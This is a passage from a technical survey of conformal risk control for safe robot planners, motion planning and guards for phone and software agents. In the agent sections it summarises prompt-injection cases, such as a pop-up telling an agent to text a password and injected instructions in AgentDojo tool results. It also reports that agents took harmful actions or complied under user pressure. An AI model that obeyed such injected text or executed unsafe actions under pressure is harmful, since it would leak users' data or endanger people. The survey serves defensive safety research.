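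Derner tried a similar rule, called a risk cap. It forbids execution when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds a threshold, set so that the planner executes at most 2% of the unsafe calibration instructions. Adding the cap to CATWAY changed the average cost by at most 0.004, and the capped planner also executed nothing unsafe. However, the cap does not guarantee that the 2% limit will hold on new instructions. With 95 unsafe calibration instructions, the limit allows the planner to execute one. Conformal risk control would allow none, because it counts the next unsafe instruction as if it were executed. The engineer would also need fresh cases to apply it, since the cap and the probabilities came from the same household instructions.

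### The person who insists

Asking about a hazardous instruction is useful only if the reply can stop the robot. CATWAY accounts for this in its penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction. One unit is for the question itself, and the other is the expected harm if the robot gives in to an insistent person 5% of the time (5% of a harm of 20).

After the reply, CATWAY estimates the probabilities again and either executes or refuses. Because it can no longer ask, it needs less confidence to execute. If the only doubt is about safety and p is the probability that the instruction is clear, executing has an expected loss of 20(1 − p) and refusing has one of 4p, so the planner executes when p is above 5/6. Before the question, the threshold was 18/19. Suppose the planner gives a 90% probability that an instruction is clear and a 10% probability that it is unsafe. It asks what the person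 wants, the person says "exactly what I said", and the estimates stay the same. The planner now executes, although it has learned nothing about the hazard.

This rarely mattered in the tests. Derner had a scripted person answer every question about an unsafe instruction with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY executed none of the three instructions it had asked about. Across CATWAY and the methods compared with it, 3 of 75 such questions led to execution (4%), close to the assumed 5%. But many of the 75 questions concern the same instructions, and a single scripted sentence is mild pressure. Some models in *SayDo* complied under pressure far more often.

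Including that weakness in the expected losses makes the robot act on some instructions that it would previously have asked about. If it gives in 90% of the time, asking about an unsafe instruction has an expected loss of 1 + 18 = 19. Asking then never has the lowest expected loss when the doubt is about safety, so the planner refuses when p is below 5/6 and executes without asking when p is above it. The calculation is correct, because a question that rarely stops the robot wastes time, but the robot's readiness to give in is what needs fixing.

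One fix is to let the planner escalate after the reply. If escalating has a loss of 1 regardless of the condition, the planner executes only when p is above 95%, refuses when p is below 25% and escalates in between. The instruction whose p stayed at 90% then goes to someone with authority over safety.

An engineer can certify a planner without predicting how people will answer its questions. When a calibration case leads to a question, the engineer counts it as an executed hazard if any option offered is harmful, whichever option the person would have chosen. The harm budget then covers even users who always choose a harmful option, as long as the robot executes only options it offered. In the worked example, one hazardous instruction led to a question. If that question offered a harmful option, the setting at t = 0.3 has three executed hazards instead of two, and the combined p-value rises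 from 0.008 to 0.033, which still passes. If a person rejects all the options and says something new, the planner has to treat it as a new instruction and repeat the hazard check from the beginning.

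## Bounding constraint violations in motion planning

After a planner decides to fetch a can of Coke, the robot still has to reach the fridge without hitting anyone. In motion planning, an unsafe error is a collision or a violated distance limit, and much of the uncertainty is about where people will walk. Conformal methods can use past errors in predicting people's movements to set a safety margin.

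### A number that must stay non-negative

A control barrier function is a number h, computed from the positions of the robot and the people around it, that must stay at or above zero for the robot to remain safe. For a robot that must keep at least 1 m from a person, one choice is

h = d² − 1,

where d is the distance between them in metres.

Checking h alone would come too late, because a fast robot can't stop the moment it reaches the limit. The robot therefore also has to obey a rule about how quickly h may fall, such as

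(rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0.

When h is large, the robot may approach quickly. As h nears zero, the robot has to slow down, and at 1 m it may not approach at all. A robot that starts safe and always obeys the rule stays safe.

For a person who is standing still, the rule gives these speed limits. The last column requires the left side of the rule to be at least 1 instead of 0:

| Distance | Fastest approach | Fastest approach with a margin of 1 |
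|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.18 m/s | must back away at 0.23 m/s |

A safety filter adds this rule to an ordinary controller by replacing each command the controller outputs with the closest command that satisfies the rule.

The rate at which h changes also depends on the person's next movement, which the robot can only predict. Suppose the robot is 2 m away, expects the person to stand still and approaches at 0.75 m/s. If the person steps towards it at 0.2 m/s, the left side of the rule falls to −0.8, which breaks the rule. With a margin of 1, the robot would have approached at only 0.5 m/s, and the left side would have been 0.2.

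### A margin from prediction errors

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use past errors to choose this margin, λ. Let z be the left side of the rule given what the person really does, and ẑ its value given the prediction. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds the margin:

L(λ) = max(0, |z − ẑ| − λ).

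In the example, the error is 0.8. A margin of 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.3, and a margin of 0.8 or more leaves no loss. The loss never increases as the margin λ grows, so conformal risk control applies.

Successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Gonzales and colleagues therefore use a weighted version of the method. It takes the smallest λ that satisfies

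(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α,

where the weights wᵢ = ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on shrink with the age of the data. The expected loss is then at most α + Δ, where Δ measures how far the data are from exchangeable. Δ is hard to compute, but it should be small if conditions change gradually and the weights suit them.

The weights limit how much a large calibration set can help. The denominator is always below 1/(1 − ρ), so with B = 1 and α = 0.01, no margin can pass unless ρ is above 0.99.

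The margin should be larger when a person's next move is harder to predict. Gonzales and colleagues simulate many encounters, calculate a margin for each time step and train a small neural network to reproduce these margins. Its inputs are the states of the robot and the person, the distance between them, the predicted value ẑ and the time step. During an encounter, the network supplies a new margin every tenth of a second. In one simulated crowd, the robot slowed and waited for a pedestrian who was turning across its path. A robot using the same rule without the margin cut across and hit someone.

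### What the proof guarantees

A limit on the average loss is not yet a limit on the probability of a violation. Gonzales and colleagues get from one to the other with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative loss with an average of at most α + Δ exceeds (α + Δ)/γ with a probability of at most γ. The robot adds this amount to λ as an extra margin. If it is safe now, then

P(h ≥ 0 at the next step) ≥ 1 − γ.

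The extra margin can be large. The experiments use α = 0.01, which the paper relates to γ = 0.99, but in the paper's own notation γ = 0.99 would guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%. A 99% guarantee requires γ = 0.01, which makes the extra margin 1 even if Δ is zero. That margin alone slows the robot to the speeds in the last column of the table. If Δ were also 0.01, the extra margin would double to 2.

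Ordinary conformal prediction would be more direct here because it can choose a margin that the error exceeds with probability at most γ, without using Markov's inequality. It would still need a correction for non-exchangeable data. Controlling the average loss is more useful when the size of a violation matters as well as its frequency. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

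The guarantee also covers only one step. One of the simulated encounters lasts 80 steps, and if each step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, about 55% of encounters would include one. Keeping the total to 1% by dividing it among the steps would require γ = 0.0125%. With α still at 0.01, the extra margin would be 80, and the robot could not approach anyone less than 9 m away. Lowering α would shrink the margin but require far more data.

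Finally, the proof covers the margin given by the calibration formula, but the robot uses the neural network's estimate of it. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is imperfect and that they therefore cannot fully guarantee safety in practice.

### Results in simulation

In the head-on test, a simulated person passed the robot on a randomly chosen side. The crowd tests used a model of human movement trained on recordings of real pedestrians, with five layouts and 100 runs of each. The rates in percent were:

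| Test | Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Barrier rule, no margin | 16 | 57 | 100 |
| Head-on | Fixed margin | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Head-on | Adaptive margin | 2 | 15 | 78 |
| Crowd | Barrier rule, no margin | 38.8 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| Crowd | Fixed margin | 10.2 | 49.0 | 31.6 |
| Crowd | Adaptive margin | 3.0 | 53.2 | 84.8 |

The adaptive margin cut collisions in the crowd by more than 90% and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. A fixed margin made the robot so cautious that it seldom reached its goal. The fixed margin also led to more collisions in the crowd than the adaptive one, perhaps because a robot that hesitates spends longer among moving people.

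Gonzales and colleagues say the robot did not quite meet its 99% safety target. The violation rates are hard to compare with that target because they appear to count whole runs, whereas the theorem covers single steps. The filter also protected only people within 3 m of the robot, and the pedestrians in the recordings had never encountered a robot.

### Counting only the errors that matter

The more common approach is to draw a region around each predicted position large enough to contain the person's true position. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues do this for a person's whole future path. They measure the distance between predicted and actual positions in recorded data and use it to calibrate a radius for each future time step. A plan that keeps the required distance from every region is safe for the whole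 journey with probability at least 1 − α.

To cover T steps at once, the method allows each step a failure probability of only α/T. With α = 5% and 20 steps, that is 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 recorded paths. The regions also grow with time because distant predictions are less accurate. Lindemann and colleagues note that planning the whole path at the start is conservative and may be infeasible, so their robot replans as it moves. Some newer systems provide a weaker guarantee. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), for a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates its radii for one step at a time.

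A region treats an error in any direction as equally bad. Suppose a robot has to stay 1 m from a pedestrian in a narrow corridor, and the prediction puts the pedestrian 2 m ahead. In four of nine past cases, the pedestrian ended up farther from the robot than predicted, by 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 m. In the other five, the pedestrian ended up closer, by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 m.

With α = 20%, conformal prediction takes the eighth smallest of the nine scores:

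| Score | Eighth smallest | Distance to keep from the predicted position | How far the robot may advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in any direction | 0.9 m | 1.9 m | 0.1 m |
| How much closer than predicted | 0.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |

In the second row, a pedestrian who moved farther away gets a score of zero. Both rows give at least an 80% probability of keeping the 1 m distance, but in the first the robot almost stops because some people walked away from it.

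*Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments* (Shin, Lee and Yang, 2025) uses a score of this kind. It shows that when a method keeps updating the regions, harmless errors can make the regions grow until the robot freezes. The disadvantage is that the score depends on the robot's position. A pedestrian walking away from one position may be walking towards another, so the system has to assess each position the robot might move to.

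The loss used by Gonzales and colleagues is partway between the two. It measures errors in the safety rule instead of errors in position, but it counts them in both directions. If the robot stands still 2 m from a person and expects them to walk away at 1 m/s, but they leave at 1.5 m/s, z is 2 higher than predicted. Calibration then treats this harmless surprise as a reason for a larger margin. The loss could instead be

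max(0, ẑ − z − λ),

which counts only predictions that were too optimistic. It is still monotone, and the safety proof still works, because the proof needs only a lower limit on z. The margin would be the same or smaller.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not affect where people go, but people may step aside for a robot or stop to look at it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out that changing the robot's behaviour can therefore invalidate a guarantee based on earlier data.

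The same approach can handle errors in the robot's own movements. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shrinks both the free space and the goal area by a calibrated distance. A plan that works in the smaller space also works for the real robot with probability at least 1 − α.

### When the margins leave no path

In a dense crowd, the regions around people can fill the whole passage. A planner that treats them as strict limits then has no solution, but a moving robot still needs a command. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, separate making a plan from checking it:

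1. The planner treats the margins as penalties instead of strict limits, so it can still propose a path when the margins leave no room.
2. A checker tests the path against the full margins for each of the next 12 prediction steps.
3. If the path fails, the checker tests a library of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking.
4. If none of them pass, the robot brakes as hard as its acceleration limits allow, and the system records the step as uncertified unless braking itself passes.

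The robot executes only the first command and then repeats the process. It also adjusts its margins as it goes so that, in the long run, prediction errors exceed them in about a fraction α of steps.

The guarantee includes the uncertified steps. Over T steps,

share of steps too close to someone ≤ α + r_T + share of steps with an undetected person or no certified movement.

This bound, like the one in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), applies to a long-run average, not to the risk of each step. If α is 5% and 10% of steps are uncertified, the bound is at least 15%. The term r_T goes to zero slowly. With the method's tuning constant set to 1, it is still about 20 percentage points after 3,000 steps.

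Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people. It reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten runs, so a 10% collision rate means one collision. With eight people walking towards the robot, a planner with strict conformal margins never arrived within the time limit and took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav. The published results do not include the number of uncertified steps, so readers cannot calculate the safety limit for these runs.

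### Learning what is unsafe from people

Some unsafe behaviour is harder to define in advance than a distance limit, such as a drone flying too low over a table or trying to go through a ladder. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated flights and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe, without having to explain why or steer the drone.

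When the drone stops, the method records its state, such as its position, angle and velocity, as an error state. It marks as suspect any new state within a distance r of a past error state. To choose r, it sorts the distances from each error state to the nearest other error state. With 25 error states and an allowed miss rate of 20%, r is the 21st smallest distance. A refined version also considers how close the new state is to states from safe flights, which reduces false alarms.

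The system gives a warning when the drone enters the suspect region. The guarantee is

P(no warning | the flight becomes unsafe) ≤ α,

on average over the flights used for calibration. Like harm per hazardous instruction, this rate does not improve just because most flights are safe. With 25 error states, α can be as low as 1/26, or 3.8%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a warning at the moment of the error counts as a success. To get an earlier warning, the person has to stop the calibration flights before a crash becomes unavoidable.

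In one simulation, a drone crashed in 52% of flights because its controller had no information about four pillars. Feldman and colleagues calibrated a warning system on 25 crashes, then ran 50 flights that ended at the first warning, and none crashed. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that looked likely to miss it. A warning system based on camera images kept its average rate of missed warnings within the chosen limit.

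A warning is more useful if the drone can still complete its flight. Feldman and colleagues added a backup controller that takes over when the planned path enters the suspect region and steers towards a path that was safe before. This reduced the crash rate from 52% to 14%. Simply forbidding the region reduced it only to 32%, because the drone crashed into corners of the pillars that the region did not cover. Avoiding the region changes where errors happen, so the original guarantee no longer applies. If the backup controller never crashed, the crash rate in this test should have been at most about 5%.

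The researchers also tested the method on a real drone. One of them reviewed 100 simulated flights through a room and stopped 52. In 30 real flights with the modified controller, the drone flew higher over the table and avoided going through the ladder, though it occasionally entered the suspect region.

If two people disagree about what is unsafe, an engineer can calibrate a region for each person and warn in either region. This keeps the miss rate within the limit for both people, but probably adds false alarms.

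### Performing a hazardous task safely

None of these methods checks whether the robot should be doing the task. A robot can carry a metal bowl across a kitchen, keep 1 m from everyone, put the bowl in the microwave and start it. The barrier function stays positive throughout because it depends only on distance.

Human flags could catch this mistake if someone stopped the robot whenever it approached the microwave with metal, but the recorded state would have to include the bowl's material. If it included only the arm's position and speed, metal and plastic bowls would look the same, and the system would either miss the hazard or warn about both.

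A robot therefore needs separate limits on the risk of choosing a hazardous task and the risk of moving unsafely while carrying out a task. The two limits add up, as RCIP's do, so setting each at 1% allows a total risk of up to 2%. The movement limit has to cover the whole task, not just each tenth of a second.

The planner can also pass task-specific safety requirements to the safety filter. For example, a robot carrying hot oil might need to stay 2 m from people instead of 1 m. The barrier rule above then uses h = d² − 4, which lowers z and ẑ by the same amount, so the prediction error in any given situation is unchanged. But the robot will take different paths, and people may react differently to them, so the engineer should still check the margin on new runs.

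## Screening the actions of software agents

A software agent on a phone can expose a password file or pay the wrong person with a single tap. Conformal risk control can screen such actions much as it screens a robot's, by setting a threshold on a risk score. The most detailed example is CORA, a safeguard for phone agents that Feng and colleagues released in April 2026.

### How CORA screens a phone action

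CORA wraps around an existing phone agent without changing it. It checks every tap, swipe or piece of typed text before the phone carries it out:

1. The Guardian, a trained model, scores the risk of the action from 0 to 1, given the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history.
2. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone executes the action.
3. If the score is higher, the Diagnostician, another trained model, explains the risk and picks a response. It can ask the user to confirm, have the agent reflect and try again, or abort the task.

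The Guardian scores the action as well as the screen because "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" may be next to each other on the same screen. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as evidence, not as instructions. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in content that the agent will read. In one test, fixing the goal cut the share of steps in which the agent executed a harmful action from 5.58% to 1.30% at the same threshold.

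Feng and colleagues show three cases on the project page. In a harmful request, a user asks the agent to let anyone edit a document of passwords, and CORA aborts. In a prompt injection, a pop-up tells the agent to text a password to someone, and CORA closes the pop-up and continues the task. In a harmless task with a risky action, the agent is about to make a one-tap purchase, and CORA asks the user to confirm.

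### Results on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on a benchmark they built, Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps, including WeChat, Taobao and a banking app. In a third of them the user wants something harmful, in a third on-screen text tries to redirect the agent, and in a third the agent is liable to make a dangerous mistake on a harmless errand. The results on the harmful tasks, in percent, were:

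| Method | Harm per step | Harm per executed step | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, unguarded | 0.40 | 0.34 | 37.50 | 0.80 |
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58 | 6.42 | 44.44 | 1.58 |
| AutoGLM with keyword filter | 24.37 | 22.59 | 47.47 | 46.15 |
| AutoGLM with model as critic | 4.30 | 7.97 | 46.46 | 3.85 |
| CORA | 4.37 | 5.34 | 79.80 | 19.23 |

AutoGLM is the phone agent that CORA guards. The paper's tables say "GPT-5", but its appendix identifies the model as the smaller GPT-5 mini.

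CORA's harm rate per step was 4.37%, higher than the 3.58% of the same agent without a guard and about eleven times GPT-5 mini's rate. However, harm per executed step fell from 6.42% to 5.34%. CORA's large lead is in goal achievement, which is the main evidence for a better trade-off.

The main text defines goal achievement as the correctness of interventions at the task level, and the appendix as the share of steps that the system executes. Neither definition measures completed tasks, and the second can't explain why an unguarded agent scores only 44.44%. The scores for CORA and all the AutoGLM versions correspond to whole numbers out of 99, such as 79/99 and 44/99, which suggests that they are shares of tasks. On the harmless tasks, the published averages imply a score of 100% for every unguarded agent and 99.58% for CORA. CORA's overall lead over AutoGLM, 89.69% to 72.22%, therefore comes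 entirely from the harmful tasks, where executing more actions is not always desirable.

Some of the other numbers are also hard to reconcile. Harm per executed step is lower than harm per step for GPT-5 mini and for the keyword filter, which should be impossible because it divides the same number of harms by fewer steps. The harm rate was also almost seven times as high with the filter as without it, even though the filter only blocks actions. Feng and colleagues blame rigid rules that miss many dangers. That would explain why the filter didn't help, but not why the harm rate was so much higher with it.

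They attribute GPT-5 mini's low harm rate to extreme caution or to stopping early. Newer models can look safe for similar reasons. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, tested agents on office tasks and found that GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% it repeated itself until it ran out of steps. GPT-5 mini was not generally inactive, however. It completed 11 of 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a separate benchmark, compared with eight for CORA and six for AutoGLM alone. With so few tasks, the difference between eight and six is weak evidence that CORA helps the agent.

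The over-intervention rate in the appendix includes every step sent to the Diagnostician, so many of the interventions behind the 19.23% rate on harmful tasks may have been justified. On harmless tasks, where every intervention is unnecessary, CORA's rate was 0.42%, or about one step in 240. CORA was much less selective on MobileRisk, a benchmark from other researchers, where it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. The critic caught 29% of the unsafe cases and flagged 10% of the safe ones.

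### What the risk budget covers

CORA sets the threshold by applying standard conformal risk control to labelled steps, with executed harm as the loss. The budget therefore limits harm per proposed step, although the paper's wording suggests a limit per executed action. On harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37% per proposed step and 5.34% per executed step, so it would meet a 5% budget only by the first measure.

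In some settings, it is possible to limit the average loss per executed action. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives each new case an e-value E, built from the calibration data so that its product with the unknown loss L averages at most 1. If the system acts only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from acting is never more than α · L · E, so it averages at most α per proposed case. To limit the average loss per executed case, the method compares the e-values of a whole batch of cases before choosing which to act on. In a batch of one, the two limits are the same. The method would suit a queue of drafted emails better than a phone agent, which proposes one tap at a time and needs the result before proposing the next.

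The 4.37% measured on Phone-Harm is useful, but the guarantee does not formally extend to that benchmark either. Feng and colleagues wrote its tasks separately from the data used for training and calibration, which prevents leakage but means the two sets of steps are not exchangeable. Suppose 10% of calibration steps are harmful and the threshold lets half of them through, for a harm rate of 5%. If 30% of the steps in a new set of tasks are harmful and the Guardian detects them equally well, the same threshold gives a harm rate of 15%.

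The budget also covers only the Guardian's decision. If the Diagnostician asks the user to confirm a rejected action and the user agrees, the loss does not count any resulting harm. This may matter in two of the paper's tests, which both used 1,075 steps, a 5% budget and the same calibrated threshold of 0.952. Executed harm was 2.42% in the test of the threshold and 5.67% in the test of the Diagnostician, which is over budget. The paper does not explain the difference, but the second figure may include actions that went ahead after the Diagnostician's review. In the second test, 36 more actions went ahead than in the first, and the number of harmful ones was 35 higher. To cover such cases, the engineer would have to calibrate on the final outcome of the whole system.

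### When the evidence is on an earlier screen

Rahman and colleagues set budgets for the parts of a single action, one for each type of argument in a tool call, but some harms become visible only across several actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a friend whose number is in a chat. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6 and taps "Confirm" at step 9. The confirmation screen looks normal to anyone who has not seen the chat.

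CORA's Guardian receives some recent history, but Phone-Harm's annotators labelled each step without using earlier screens. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) criticizes Phone-Harm for this and for not recording what each action did. If a label misses the harm in a mistaken payment, for example, calibration will count that payment as safe.

MobileGrail is a small guard model that runs on the phone and tracks what the user authorized and what the agent has done. It judges separately whether an action commits a violation and whether to block it. It can therefore block a payment as soon as the agent picks the wrong recipient, without treating every tap on a contact as unsafe. On 210 unsafe runs, MobileGrail's training raised the share of violations stopped from 64.5% to 76.2% and cut premature interventions from 58.6% to 5.2%. The method provides no statistical bound on the violations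 it misses.

Guard models that judge single actions well may also do little to make whole tasks safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) had guard models classify 324 computer actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and the best model was right 79.9% of the time. They then used that model to guard an agent on 45 ordinary tasks with added hazards, such as extra files that a careless shortcut would overwrite. With the guard, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28.

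### Weak steps behind an acceptable answer

A check on only the last step can miss an earlier failure. For example, an agent might take a supplier's bank details from an outdated file and then write a well-formatted payment request to the wrong account.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, express this in a short formula. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. The risk of accepting a failed run is then

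E[A · V] + E[A · (1 − V) · U].

Calibrating on final answers controls only the first term. If that term is 2% and another 6% of runs have an acceptable answer that depends on a failed step, the total is 8%.

Their method, ToolChain-CRC, therefore treats each complete run as one calibration case. It scores the risk of every step and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) ⋯ (1 − s_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined score of 0.35, so several low scores can together lead to a rejection. Conformal risk control then sets a limit on the combined score. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. To handle changed conditions, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one and is more conservative when few do.

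In the main test, a program answered questions by retrieving passages from Wikipedia articles and sometimes calling a counting tool. Opoku and Banahene then made retrieval harder and added more tasks that needed the tool. With a risk target of 8%, calibrating only on final answers let through failures in 35.5% of tasks, while ToolChain-CRC let them through in 5.5%. ToolChain-CRC did so by intervening in 86% of tasks, compared with 56% for calibration on final answers. It accepted only about 14% of runs, so the failures it let through made up roughly 40% of accepted runs.

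The test is weak evidence about failures hidden by a correct final answer, because in the harder half the final answer was wrong in 90% of tasks. Treating the run as a whole was also not enough by itself, since a version without the adjustments for changed conditions let through 22.9%. The program used no language model, and the comparison was with a check on final answers, not with a screen on every action like CORA's.

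If a system rejects a run after it finishes, it can withhold an answer but cannot undo a payment it has already sent. ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm that can stop a run partway through, but the theorem for the alarm limits only the rate of false alarms, not the rate of missed ones.

### Harmless calls that add up to harm

Harm can also come from a combination of calls that are each harmless. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organization, which leaks the field.

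Even if the labels mark the email as harmful, an average over steps can hide it. If every run has 20 steps and ends in a leak, the harm rate is 5% per step and 100% per run. G-CARB, released in October 2026, therefore limits the share of runs in which harm occurs:

1. Before each call, a simple scoring formula rates its risk, using the proposed call and selected earlier records.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the agent stops and hands over to a person or a sandbox.
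3. A ledger covers everything the agent did before stopping. The loss is 1 if the ledger contains any harm, even if the agent later repaired it.

A higher threshold lets the agent run for longer and can only add harm, so the loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies. The gate does nothing until it stops the agent, so for calibration researchers need to record each run only once, without the gate, and can then work out where every threshold would have stopped it. This would not work for CORA's "reflect" response, which changes what the agent does next.

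Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks while some of the tool results contain injected instructions. They recorded 984 runs from each of two older Qwen models. For comparison, they also calibrated a gate on harm per executed step, with these results:

| Agent | Budget | Harm per step | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
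| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step-level gate met its budget every time but prevented no harm in three of the four settings. The gate differs from CORA and received only the current call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting by step.

With a 5% budget, G-CARB kept harm to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. It stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and almost all of the Qwen3 runs. The share of tasks the Qwen2.5 agent finished alone fell from 43.6% to about 17%.

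G-CARB chooses which earlier records to score by tracing how private data reaches the proposed call, for example through a shared file identifier or copied text. On AgentDojo, scoring the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well. The scoring formula adds risk for any private record included, related or not, so including fewer records prevents needless stops. Tracing did help in a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. Every gate stopped all the leaks, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while a gate that scored the full history stopped a third of them and a gate that scored only the current call stopped two thirds.

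A gate without access to the relevant history has to stop harmless actions to stay within its risk budget. Suppose a share p of emails are leaks and the gate can't distinguish them from the rest. It must then send both kinds with the same probability q, so its risk is p · q. If p = 20% and the budget is 5%, q can be at most 25%, so the gate has to stop at least three quarters of the harmless emails.

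The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger records. The ledger detects leaked data by matching exact copies of marked text, so an agent that paraphrased the certificate could leak it unnoticed. Nobody has checked the ledger independently against human judgement.

Some combinations are harmful without a leak. In one task by Zhou and colleagues, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In such tasks, general-purpose agents running on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, although they nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact.

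Tracing private data would not catch this booking. The guard would have to compare the two facts, which requires both pages. Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash whether it was safe to proceed. The model distinguished harmful bookings from harmless ones well when it was given all the relevant screens, but not at all when it was given only the client's page or only the session's page.

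## Long tasks, changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the new case resembles the calibration cases. This assumption can fail because the steps of a task depend on one another, because the world or the planner's model changes after calibration, or because a new caution setting changes the situations the planner meets. It fails completely when someone designs an instruction to get past the planner's hazard check.

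### How a small risk per step adds up

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, a task with T steps has a 1 − 0.99^T chance of at least one harm. For 50 steps, this is about 39%.

Steps are rarely independent. A robot that misreads a bottle's label at step 5 may act on the mistake at every later step. Opoku and Banahene show that the risk of a whole run lies between the largest risk of any single step and the sum of all the step risks. For a risk of 1% per step, this gives:

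| Steps | Harms always occur in the same runs | Independent steps | No run has more than one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

To keep the total risk of a 50-step task within 1%, however the steps depend on one another, an engineer has to limit the risk at each step to 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 labelled steps. If the steps were known to be independent, the limit would rise only to 0.0201%.

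Calibrating on single steps is also a problem if harms tend to cluster in a few bad runs, because 5,000 steps from 100 tasks then contain much less evidence than 5,000 unrelated steps. Calibrating on whole tasks, as RCIP does, allows for any dependence between steps, and a 1% budget needs only 99 tasks. At 50 steps each, that is 4,950 steps, so the labelling takes about as much work. Lin and colleagues also suggest calibrating on whole runs when there are enough labels. They note that few researchers have measured the dependence between steps in deployed agents, so an engineer cannot assume that it is weak.

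With whole-task labels, there is also no need to decide which step caused the harm. If a robot lays a towel beside the hob at step 3 and starts a fire by lighting the burner at step 30, the loss for the whole task counts one fire, whichever step is blamed. *DreamGuard* (2026), a safeguard for language-model agents, defines the first hazard step as the earliest one whose action would directly trigger the harm, which here is lighting the burner. It scores the risk accumulated over the run separately from the immediate hazard.

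The new tasks still have to resemble the calibration tasks, including in length. If a planner causes harm in 1% of 10-step tasks and its steps are independent, it will cause harm in about 4.9% of 50-step tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration results separately for each task length.

### When the world or the model changes

*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons old data may no longer apply to a robot that moves among people or vehicles. In a home, the change could be a new appliance or a child who has learned to walk.

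The planner's language model can also change. The engineer can partly correct for this by running the stored calibration cases through the new model. The old harm labels still apply where the new model proposes the same actions, but any new proposals need new labels.

Damage to the robot is another such change. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, simulated four-legged robots and humanoids with weakened motors, added loads or slippery feet. After each robot did two low-risk test walks, a planner used the results to choose a route or decline the mission. The loss was the share of missions in which the planner chose a route that the robot could not reliably complete. The researchers used 100 robots, each treated as one calibration case, to limit the expected loss to 5%.

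At that limit, planners that predicted the outcome of each route declined 7% to 8% of missions with the four-legged robots. A planner that had learned to directly pick a route declined about 32%, because it could not switch to a safer route when its first choice was too risky.

The 5% limit covers new robots only if their damage and missions come from the same mix as in calibration. Iqbal and Kumar say it does not extend to more severe damage or to new combinations of terrain. They added a guard that makes a robot decline its missions if its test walks look unfamiliar. The guard stops at most 5% of robots from the original population on average, but it is not guaranteed to stop a robot with worse damage.

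### Reweighting old cases

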